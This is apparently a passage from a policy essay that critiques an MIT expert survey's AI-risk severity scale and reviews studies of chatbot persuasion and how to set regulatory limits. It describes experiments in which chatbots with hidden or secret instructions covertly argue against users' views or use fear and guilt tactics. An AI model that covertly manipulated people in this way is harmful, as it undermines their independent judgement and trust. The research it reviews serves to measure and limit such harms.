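For each risk, the experts assumed that governments and organisations would carry on as they do now, with no extra precautions against AI. They then spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030, so 5 points meant a 5% chance. The researchers described every level for ten kinds of harm, namely deaths and injuries, damage to infrastructure, damage to property, damage to the environment, financial loss, toxic content, discrimination, and harm to human rights, democratic norms and privacy. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy.

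On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | Average severity, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 3.49 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 3.49 |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 3.49 |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 3.47 |
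| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 3.44 |

The experts also rated a future in which governments and organisations take practical, cost-effective precautions. Five risks stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%. These chances can't be added together because one disaster could make another more likely. The researchers didn't ask how likely it was that at least one would happen.

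The researchers could track invitations to 826 people, 20% of whom took part. The rest of the panel came through a public form and professional networks. The panel had 272 experts, and 214 finished all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who work on a risk and volunteer for a survey about it are probably more worried than most. They also cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters did.

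The typical expert expected harm at around the middle level, "substantial", but experts disagreed most, and sharply, about how many points to give "catastrophic". The intervals in the table show only the uncertainty in the panel's average, and individual answers varied much more widely.

The researchers' summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, adds that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under most established frameworks. This is surely right if catastrophe means deaths. HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people is once in 5,000 years, or about 0.1% over five years. A 10% chance is a hundred times higher, and a million deaths is 20,000 times as many as 50. But the experts could also have assigned probability to "catastrophic" because they expected $100 billion in losses, and HSE's limit does not cover financial losses.

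### What the rows imply

Harms at the same level of the scale may appear equally bad, but three of the ten columns are enough to test whether they are.

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| 2 Minor | None, but some serious injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
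| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

If harms in the same row were equivalent, then at the top of level 3, 99 deaths would be as bad as losing $100 million, or about $1 million per death. At the top of level 4, a million deaths would be as bad as losing $10 billion, or $10,000 per death, about a hundredth as much. Sunstein reported that American agencies were valuing a life at about $9 million.

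The two columns stop matching because level 4 covers a much wider range of deaths than of money. It runs from 100 deaths to a million, a factor of 10,000, while the dollar range beside it spans only a factor of 100. To keep to $1 million per death, the researchers would have had to end level 4 at 10,000 deaths. Under the current bands, a disaster that killed 900,000 people would be "severe", while a $100 billion loss, which those agencies would have weighed against about 11,000 deaths, would be "catastrophic". The rows could still be consistent if each extra death mattered less than the one before. I doubt anyone believes that, and HSE's stricter treatment of large accidents implies the opposite.

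We can spot this problem because deaths and dollars are numbers. The democracy column could be just as inconsistent with the others, but nobody could calculate the mismatch. Some of its pairings with dollar losses do look odd, though. Level 4 puts an authoritarian takeover next to losses of at most $10 billion, which is less than four times what the Exxon Valdez survey found American households would pay to prevent one oil spill. Level 2 puts election interference next to losses of at most $1 million. A regulator who took the Level 2 pairing literally would never ask a developer to spend $5 million on halving the pension assistant's lean, even if the lean were certain to decide the referendum.

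Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across types of harm. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million, and say that fixing this would take a separate Delphi study. They adapted the table from two existing scales and tested it on six people. During the test, they raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. This left a gap, and one expert asked which level to choose for a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion.

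The 272 experts estimated probabilities but had no say in which harms were treated as equally severe. AI expertise is much more useful for estimating probabilities than for comparing severity. The UN principles ask companies to consult the people who might be harmed, but there was no such step here.

Journalists have already treated different harms in the same row of a severity scale as interchangeable. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that the experts saw a 20% chance of AI either acquiring the ability to make dangerous weapons or doing harm on a scale that "could kill millions". Some of the probability the experts assigned may well refer to millions of deaths. But one expert, commenting on weapons and cyberattacks, argued that cyberattacks already do enough economic damage to count as catastrophic, a label that doesn't require any deaths.

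### The worst harm hides the others

When an AI risk can cause several kinds of harm, experts were to rate it at the highest severity level among them, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that published the data. The rule is easy to follow, and it avoids averaging a terrible harm with nine trivial ones, which would make the risk look moderate. But a risk that costs $50 million scores the same as one that costs $50 million, kills 50 people and suppresses votes.

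This rule is especially bad for harms to democracy, because financial losses often reach a high severity level first. One expert who rated false information noted that scams already cost Australia around $10 billion a year, and far more worldwide, so some of the 12.8% chance of catastrophe from false information reflects expected losses from fraud. Another expert, rating disinformation campaigns, looked only at the democratic norms column. These two experts' ratings went into separate averages, but two experts rating the same risk could also have used different columns, and the published averages don't show which columns they used.

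Worse, the table has no column for independent judgement, so experts had to rate the loss of human agency and autonomy, one of the 24 risks, in terms of other harms. One expert ruled out negligible harm because uses of AI that erode agency had already caused losses of more than $10,000. Another pointed to suicides among people who rely on AI for emotional support. For the concentration of power, an expert estimated how much investors would lose if large companies squeezed out rival AI start-ups. These are real harms, but they are not the loss of autonomy or the concentration of power that the experts were asked about.

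The missing column may explain why overreliance on AI ranked only 20th of the 24 risks by severity, but eighth when all 272 experts picked the three risks that worried them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been weighing concerns that the severity table doesn't fully capture. They also suggest that people voting on risks outside their own field may have picked the ones they had heard about.

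### Vague words and missing baselines

The human rights column shows how hard it is to separate levels by adjectives. Level 2 covers "significant to severe restrictions" and level 3 covers "major to widespread rights violations." Both levels affect thousands of people, so the expert has to decide whether a severe restriction is less bad than a major violation, even though "severe" is also the name of level 4.

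The privacy column is better because it counts the people affected, with up to 1,000 at level 2 and up to a million at level 3. The democracy column has no such count, so an authoritarian takeover scores the same in Iceland as in India. It also gives no duration for the harm, though "lock-in" at level 5 suggests permanence. The UN test keeps gravity, number of people affected and reversibility separate, while the survey's scale combines them into one score.

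The survey also did not specify a baseline for harm. One expert asked whether harm meant all the harm that AI does or only the excess over a world without AI. Another complained that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the $100 billion loss would be catastrophic by definition, even if everyone else were flourishing. Several experts treated $20 billion a year as the catastrophic threshold, presumably by dividing $100 billion by five years. That reading adds up small losses over time, which suits diffuse harms, but someone who pictured a single disaster would have given a lower number for the same future.

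### Risk matrices

Organisations often combine a severity scale with a likelihood scale to form a risk matrix, a grid in which every cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, often fewer than one in ten, because it puts very different risks into the same cell. A matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples of this, which involves two hazards from leaking fuel.

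In an invented example using the survey's money bands, a company scores likelihood as 1 for anything up to 10%, 2 for up to 50% and 3 above that, then multiplies it by the severity level. A cyberattack on a payment system has a 9% chance of costing $9 billion, so it scores 1 × 4 = 4. A chatbot that issues wrong refunds has a 60% chance of costing $2 million, so it scores 3 × 3 = 9. The company deals with the refunds first, although their expected loss is $1.2 million and the cyberattack's is $810 million.

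Mistakes like this accumulate when the likely harms are small and the large ones are unlikely. Cox found that a matrix can then do worse than ranking the risks at random. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains his argument, notes that this pattern is common in practice. It's certainly common in AI, where small errors happen every day and disasters are unlikely.

The MIT survey avoided half of this problem by asking for percentages instead of likelihood bands, but the other half returned when the researchers averaged the severity levels. In MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a risk with a 20% chance of level 1, 30% of level 2, 30% of level 3, 15% of level 4 and 5% of level 5 gets an average severity of 2.55. This average treats the step from "negligible" to "minor" as equal to the step from "severe" to "catastrophic". By the same method, if the company loses nothing when neither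 event happens, the cyberattack scores 0.91 × 1 + 0.09 × 4 = 1.27 and the refunds score 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2, so the refunds still wrongly rank above the cyberattack.

Three risks in the survey have the same average score, 3.49, even though their chances of catastrophe range from 16.6% to 21.5%. The percentages for each severity level are much more informative than the average, which I'd ignore.

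### Why use scales anyway

Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, lists Cox's objections to matrices but still finds them very effective for getting timely results in a workshop. This defence is modest but fair, because a committee with an afternoon to sort forty risks won't build a probabilistic model of each, and even a crude scale may be better than letting the most outspoken member decide.

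Scales also work better for comparing harms within a single column than across a row. Almost everyone would agree that an authoritarian takeover is worse than voter suppression, which is worse than a few irregularities at the polls. Ranking these harms doesn't require converting them into deaths or dollars. A regulator could set a limit on the chance of reaching level 3 for democratic norms without considering the other nine columns. That chance would be hard to estimate, but the meaning of the limit would be fairly clear.

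Filling in a scale also makes people's disagreements more specific. When asked about AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain, one expert in the survey gave a low chance of harm, reasoning that any bad effects belonged under other risks on the list. Another blamed such systems for deaths from misdiagnosis and plane crashes. General statements of concern about transparency would have hidden this difference in counting, which the researchers can now address by changing the question.

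A better scale for the harms in the pension case would score each kind of harm separately and define the levels by things an observer could check. For independent judgement, the lowest level might be that regular users do slightly worse on a reasoning test without their assistant, and recover within a month of giving it up. The highest might be that most school leavers can't follow an argument about a new law on their own, and that too few teachers are left who could teach them. These descriptions cover gravity, the number of people affected and reversibility. I'd want teachers and users, as well as AI experts, to help write the levels in between.

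## Measuring what AI does to opinion and to independent judgement

Deciding whether an assistant has crossed a limit, or which level of a severity scale it has reached, requires measuring its effect on people. Most experiments so far have measured opinion by asking people what they think before and after a conversation.

### What a single conversation does

The largest experiments, reported by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 participants, all adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for the statement, then rated it again. Their agreement rose by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no such conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive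 combination of model, training and instructions would raise agreement by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

Models told to argue from facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point. This is somewhat reassuring about assistants like Ruth's, which used what it knew of her mother's poverty, but the models in the experiment knew only a few details about each participant.

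Fact-checking software, which the researchers tested against human fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, but nearly 30% were inaccurate in the most persuasive set-ups. The inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product of making more claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

Training after the main run also mattered more than size. The researchers estimated that a model built with ten times as much computing power would be about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because of this later training. An ordinary update can therefore change a model's influence more than a new generation does, and a developer that tested only its big launches would miss the change.

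Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran the same kind of test with people in place of the model and offered the best of them prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 |
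| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters, after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI models | 13 to 14 |

The models were more persuasive than the debaters largely because they wrote more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to the debaters' length and speed, it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. A developer could perhaps make a chatbot less persuasive by making it write less.

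The models were also better than human canvassers at persuading people to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to a model gave 21 pence more than a control group, and those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the same charity gave 7 pence more.

These points measure strength of agreement, so a shift of 13 points does not mean that 13% of people changed sides. Someone who moves from 20 to 33 still disagrees. But of the participants who opposed the statement at first, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

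Much of the effect wears off. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of it remained after a month. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that about 57% remained after five weeks on the question of college fees for undocumented immigrants. The longest follow-up was in the contest with the debaters and canvassers, where the organisers wrote to participants again after five to ten months. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

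### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Chen and colleagues separate persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Experiments that pay people to discuss politics guarantee the first step, but real campaigns have to compete for attention. Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning, but would be much harder to use on a large scale. The chatbots they tested were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), seven newer models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements, which makes getting people to receive the message the main obstacle.

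In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) left that first step to chance. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version with secret instructions to argue against their existing views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The others kept the ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

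The researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a yes-or-no vote. Eight weeks of covert argument moved the vote by 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

Basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered an argument about it, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% had encountered one. The researchers estimate that even these participants' opinions shifted only about a fifth as far as those of people who had the open conversation. The remarks about basic income typically totaled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation, and people who encountered more of them were no more persuaded.

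The covert group was also more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it, though it used the chatbot just as much. Velez and colleagues regard this as a commercial deterrent to covert persuasion. That is plausible for a company that pushes a cause on purpose. But the pension assistant's accidental lean would appear mostly in answers to people who had asked about pensions, so the assistant would not need to steer the conversation and might arouse less suspicion.

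A determined company could probably influence people more than this experiment did, because the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, and training a model to persuade makes it more effective. However, they chose a subject on which few Americans have fixed views and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. An election fought over familiar issues would be harder to influence.

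### Counting tactics instead of changed minds

If the number of manipulative tactics in a model's transcripts predicted how many people changed their minds, it could be used to estimate that outcome as well as to measure process harm.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro's ability to manipulate people. The nine studies, run at Google DeepMind, had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, and covered public policy, personal finance and health. Some participants talked to a model with a hidden goal, such as getting them to favour a riskier investment fund. Others talked to a model that had the same kind of goal and was also told to use tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. A comparison group read cards that argued for one side.

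In the policy studies, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to, and in 8.8% when given only the goal. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two. A developer could therefore cut manipulative replies by two thirds with little change in the effect on opinion.

People whose conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to adopt the model's position, while people who read attacks on another group were more likely to. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when it was already failing to persuade.

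The model's success in one subject did not predict its success in another. It was most effective on finance and least effective on health, where the version with only a goal strengthened people's existing beliefs less often than the baseline cards did. This was partly because the health cards posed as reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive. Participants in India also differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a developer that tested its assistant on British voters would learn little about its effect on Indian patients.

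Another process measure is how often a model agrees to persuade at all. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked models to argue for things that almost everybody condemns, such as mass murder. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost always refused. Gemini 3 Pro complied about 90% of the time, but only about 25% of the time when set to reason for longer. Newer models have since replaced all three. A limit on compliance would therefore have to specify the settings and the wording of the requests, or a developer could choose the ones that gave the lower figure.

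### Signs of lost judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic and elsewhere, used Claude Opus 4.5 to look for signs that people were handing over their judgement in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. For each conversation, the model rated from none to severe the risk that the user would come away with a false picture of reality, the risk that they would leave moral judgements to the chatbot, and the risk that they would let it make personal decisions for them.

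The most common kind of severe case, a possible distortion of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 cases. Moderate or severe signs of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1% of those about software.

The researchers also searched for evidence that the harm had occurred, such as a user who sent a message Claude had drafted and then wrote back to say they regretted it. They found actions of this kind in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that a user had adopted a false belief in 0.048%. These are minimums, since few people return to a chatbot to report a regret. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe signs more favourably than the average conversation, so a developer that trains its model on such ratings could make the problem worse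 while increasing user satisfaction.

The grading is fairly rough. More than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The model also grades each conversation separately, so it would miss someone who slowly stops thinking for herself over two years of sensible conversations.

Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as a harm only if people need that skill to see the world accurately or act on their own values. In a 2024 study, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues measured a loss of skill among nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey who were practising mathematics. Students with a plain version of GPT-4 solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly than students without it, but did 17% worse than them in a later exam that everyone took unaided. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the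 loss. Political judgement may not behave like school mathematics, but researchers could use the same design to test whether AI weakens it.

AI may also make people's work and opinions more alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found in 2024 that readers rated short stories more highly when the writers had got ideas from GPT-4, but those stories were also more like one another. The basic-income experiment shows how the same thing could happen to opinion. The open conversation moved supporters towards opposition by 0.42 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely opinions were spread) and opponents towards support by 0.22. If equal numbers on each side had that conversation, average opinion would fall by only (0.42 − 0.22) / 2 = 0.10, but the gap between the two camps would shrink by 0.64. The change in the average would be about a sixth of the change in the gap, so a limit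 on the average alone would miss most of the effect.

### An estimate for a whole country

Experiments measure the effect on people who took part. To estimate the effect on a country, we also need to know how many people would have such conversations and how much of the effect would survive:

Net shift = share of people exposed × average shift × share that lasts − what opposing influence cancels

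The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 American adults in October 2026 and found that 8% were using AI chatbots for election information (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). If every one of them had an openly persuasive conversation, and all the chatbots took the same side, national opinion would immediately shift by 8% × 21 = 1.68 points. If 40% of the effect remained after a month, the shift would be 0.67 points. If rival campaigns and news coverage then cancelled half of that, the net shift would be 0.34 points, or about 168,000 people in a country with 50 million adults, like the one in the pension example.

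The next table varies the figures. For a single provider, it uses a survey by the research group Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos, which found that 4.3% of American adults had used Claude in the past week. About half of American adults use chatbots, so the 8% of adults who ask them about elections are roughly one in six chatbot users. If Claude's users are typical in this respect, about 0.7% of American adults ask it about elections.

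| Case | Exposed | Shift, in points | Lasts | Cancelled | Net shift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chatbots, after a month | 8% | 21 | 40% | Half | 0.34 |
| All chatbots, after five to ten months | 8% | 21 | 15% | Half | 0.13 |
| All chatbots, after a month, no opposition | 8% | 21 | 40% | None | 0.67 |
| One provider of Claude's size, after a month | 0.7% | 21 | 40% | Half | 0.03 |
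| Half of all adults ask, after a month | 50% | 21 | 40% | Half | 2.1 |
| Covert lean that continues, half of all adults | 50% | 1 | All | None | 0.5 |

The results differ by a factor of 70, mostly because of differences in exposure, the figure most likely to change as more people consult chatbots. The 1-point shift in the last row already accounts for users who never saw the argument, and it persists in full because the lean is ongoing.

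The 21-point figure is almost certainly too high for this purpose. It comes from conversations in which the chatbot argued against each participant's own view, whereas a one-sided campaign would spend much of its effort on people who already agreed. Most political conversations with chatbots are also unlike these. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of data released by Anthropic that political scientists at the research group Free Systems carried out, reports that only 3% of such conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

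It is less clear whether the people who ask are easy to persuade. Velez and colleagues expect them to be politically engaged people, whose views are hardest to change. But one reader replied to Free Systems that he uses chatbots for obscure local elections that the news ignores, and voters may have no existing views on those.

Two campaigns with equal access to the same model may not cancel each other out, either. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, the models were substantially more persuasive when they argued for the Democratic position than for the Republican one. If a similar difference held for the issue at stake, opinion would shift even if each user heard one side chosen at random.

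### The smallest shift an experiment can find

Many of the shifts in the table are too small for an ordinary experiment to detect. Suppose that 50% of people without the assistant favour the pension reform and 51% of people with it do. The number needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two percentages written as fractions. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. With 0.50 and 0.51, this comes to 7.84 × 0.4999 / 0.0001, or about 39,000 people in each group.

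| True difference, starting from 50% | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 21 points | 81 |
| 5 points | 1,560 |
| 1 point | 39,000 |
| 0.5 points | 157,000 |
| 0.1 points | 3.9 million |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people. The break-even calculation for the pension assistant narrowed the limit to between 0.1 and 0.5 points. Hardly any university could run a study large enough to check even the 0.5-point limit, but the developer could, because it has 10 million users.

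Researchers need fewer people if they record everyone's opinion beforehand, because this accounts for much of the variation between people. Velez and colleagues did this, and it seems to have roughly halved the number they needed. But their estimate of the covert chatbot's effect on the vote, 1 point, has a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect could be zero or more than three times the estimate. To detect a 1-point shift reliably, they would have needed about 37,000 people instead of the 2,566 who finished. Their finer scale, which combined three questions about basic income, only just detected an effect. A scale like that can show that opinion moved, but not how many votes would change.

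A rule that penalised a developer only when a study found a statistically significant shift would reward small studies, because they are less likely to detect one. Kowal and colleagues make a similar complaint about Google's own tests of Gemini 3 Pro. On one measure, the odds that a participant changed sides were more than double those for the previous model, but there were too few data to rule out chance, and Google reported no evidence of greater manipulative success.

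The example limit in the first section avoids this by requiring the developer to show, with 95% confidence, that the shift is at most 1 point. The covert chatbot would fail, because its interval reaches 3.7 points. Even a fairly harmless product would need a very large study to pass. If its true shift were 0.5 points, distinguishing that from 1 point would take about 157,000 people in each group, by the same formula.

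### Tracing a shift to one provider

Suppose public opinion on pensions in a country moves by 2 points in a year. To enforce a limit, a regulator has to know how much of the change came from one company's assistant.

The company's usage data are the best record of exposure. Free Systems found that politics made up about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in April and May 2026, and that the share rose by about 20% in eight states that held primary elections in May, compared with 22 states that voted later. This comparison is fairly convincing evidence that the elections caused the rise. But measured exposure depends heavily on what counts as politics. In Anthropic's figures for one week in September, elections and voting accounted for 0.51% of conversations, while politics, public policy and social issues together accounted for 5.75%. Using the broader definition would multiply the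 exposure in the estimate above by about eleven.

Usage data also leave out what people believed before they asked and what they did afterwards. In a pilot project, Anthropic analysed about 250,000 conversations for each of several outside research groups, and one of the samples spanned the release of a new model so that researchers could compare usage before and after. This comparison can show that people began to use the assistant differently, but it is poor evidence about opinion because the news changes over the same weeks.

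A developer can do better by randomly splitting users into two groups, withholding a feature from one, and surveying both later. Since chance decides who gets the feature, any difference in opinion beyond sampling error is due to the feature. The pension assistant's developer could detect a 1-point effect with 39,000 people in each group, which together make up fewer than 1% of its users.

Comparing people with and without a feature underestimates its effect on opinion when the people without it get the same influence elsewhere. If a quarter of them used a rival assistant with the same lean, a true effect of 1 point would be measured as 0.75, and the developer would need about 70,000 people in each group to detect it. If all of them did, the measured difference would be zero, however far the two products together had shifted opinion across the country. An experiment on one feature, such as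 the assistant's memory of past conversations, also misses any lean that the assistant has with or without that feature.

National surveys measure the combined effect of everything that influences opinion, including rival assistants and everyday conversation, so they are bad at isolating the effect of one company. A survey the size of Pew's would include about 420 people who use chatbots for election information, and the margin of error on their opinions would be nearly 5 points. It would include about 230 weekly users of Claude, with a margin of more than 6 points. A much larger survey would reduce these margins, but people who choose a particular assistant would probably still differ from everybody else in age, education and politics.

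Repeated surveys of the same people would help, particularly if a company launched its product in some regions before others. Researchers could then compare the regions, as Free Systems compared states with early primaries to states with late ones.

One kind of evidence points to a single company without any of these problems. Velez and colleagues note that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot says, so outsiders can repeatedly ask it the same questions and look for changes in its answers. An auditor who found that one assistant consistently gave the reform's advantages more space than its costs would know which company's assistant it was. She would still not know how many people it had persuaded, and the DeepMind studies suggest that she could not work this out from the number of slanted or manipulative answers.

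## Ways of choosing the limit

An auditor who knows exactly how far an assistant has moved public opinion still has to decide how much movement is acceptable. Regulators have at least six rules for setting that limit. The table applies them to the share of people who favour the pension reform in a country of 50 million adults, where 1 point of opinion is 500,000 people. The pension assistant, which changed the minds of 100,000 of its 10 million users, moves national opinion by 0.2 points a year. All the figures about this country are invented.

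| Rule | What goes in | Yearly limit that comes out | Value judgement behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore anything smaller than ordinary variation | How much opinion moves in a normal year | 4 points, or 0.1 | Past swings did no harm |
| Match influences that people already accept | The effect of newspapers and adverts | 0.5 points, or 0.0005 | People accept what they put up with |
| Allow nothing worse than today | The present state of affairs | 0 | Today is good enough |
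| Stop short of a tipping point | A curve of damage against cause | Depends on the curve | Damage below the tipping point is tolerable |
| Reduce as far as practicable | A list of available precautions | Whatever remains, here 0.1 points | Some precautions ask too much |
| Ban the conduct | A description of the conduct | No figure for opinion | The conduct is wrong even if it changes nothing |

### Ordinary variation

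Suppose support for the reform typically moves by about 2 points from year to year. A common statistical convention treats a change as unusual when it is about twice the typical size, so a regulator following it would ignore any shift below 4 points. The pension assistant's shift of 0.2 points would pass.

The problem is that ordinary changes go up in some years and down in others, while a lean pushes the same way every year. Over ten years, random changes of 2 points a year typically add up to about 6 points (2 × √10), but a lean of 2 points a year adds up to 20.

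The limit also depends on how the polling was done. Two polls of 1,000 people, taken a year apart, typically differ by about 2 points even if nobody has changed their mind, because they reached different people. A country with small polls would appear to have volatile opinions and would get a loose limit for that reason alone.

German railway engineers use a much stricter version for deaths, called minimum endogenous mortality. They start from the lowest natural death rate of any age group, about 2 in 10,000 a year among the young, and let a new transport system add no more than a twentieth of it, because a person may be exposed to about 20 technical systems. A twentieth of the ordinary 2-point change would give a limit of 0.1 points, and the pension assistant would fail. Nothing in the polling data supports doubling the 2 points over dividing them by 20.

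### Influences that people already accept

In 1969 Chauncey Starr published *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* in *Science*. He assumed that, through trial and error, a society reaches a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of its technologies, so researchers can infer this balance from statistics. This method is called revealed preference. Starr compared deaths per hour of exposure with the monetary value of the benefits for activities such as hunting, flying and using electricity. He concluded that people accept about 1,000 times more risk in activities they choose than in those imposed on them, and that accepted risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would raise the accepted risk about eightfold.

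He used similar reasoning for nuclear power. As Khlaaf and Myers West recount, he recommended an upper bound equal to the risks of routine living that people normally accept, about 1 in 10,000 a year. HSE's upper limit for members of the public is the same.

A limit on shifts in opinion could be based on the influence of the press. If a newspaper campaign moves its readers by 2 points and a quarter of adults read the paper, it moves the country by 0.5 points, compared with 0.2 for the pension assistant. But readers mostly know their paper's politics and choose it anyway, while nobody chose the assistant's lean. Applying Starr's factor of 1,000 for imposed risks lowers the limit from 250,000 people to 250, which no survey could detect. That factor was estimated from deaths, and there is no reason to think it holds for opinions, but the limit still depends heavily on whether an assistant's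 users count as volunteers.

The ratio may not hold for deaths either. In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen reanalyzed Starr's data and found the results far too sensitive to assumptions and to how he had handled the data.

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) instead asked people what risks they would accept, a method now known as expressed preference. Seventy-six members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and said what level of risk would be acceptable for each. The participants saw little systematic relation between existing risks and benefits, and generally thought the existing risks too high. Risk rose with benefit only after the researchers adjusted the risks to the levels participants would accept.

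A serious problem for Starr's method is that people may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or can't avoid it. A regulator who bases a limit on the current influence of newspapers and advertisers treats the distribution of that influence as something people agreed to, when many would say that media owners already have too much.

Expressed preference has its own weaknesses. Seventy-six members of one organisation are not a representative sample of the public, and most people have little idea how much a newspaper influences its readers. People also tend to believe that propaganda works on others but not on themselves, which communication researchers call the third-person effect. Survey respondents might therefore support strict limits on influences over other people but see no need for limits on their own assistant.

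### Nothing worse than today

French railways have a rule that a new system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. The rule is attractive because nobody has to say how safe is safe enough. If a regulator applied it to opinion, it would forbid any additional distortion, even from an assistant that taught millions of people how pensions work. Nobody can prove that a shift is exactly zero, so the regulator would also have to choose a tolerance, which is the same problem as choosing the limit.

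In practice "today" often means the products already on sale, so the limit can rise without anyone deciding to raise it. Suppose five companies each sell an assistant that moves national opinion by 0.2 points in the same direction, for a total of 1 point. The regulator approves a new version if it moves opinion at most 10% more than the most slanted assistant on the market. The companies take turns releasing new versions, and each uses the full 10%. The first new version moves opinion by 0.22 points, the next by 0.242, and the twentieth by 0.2 × 1.1²⁰ = 1.35. By then each company has released four versions, perhaps over two years, and the five assistants on sale together move opinion by 5.6 points.

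For any single release, the companies can reasonably argue that blocking it protects nobody if users would switch to a rival with the same lean. But the argument fails for the twenty releases together, because the rivals became so slanted under the same rule.

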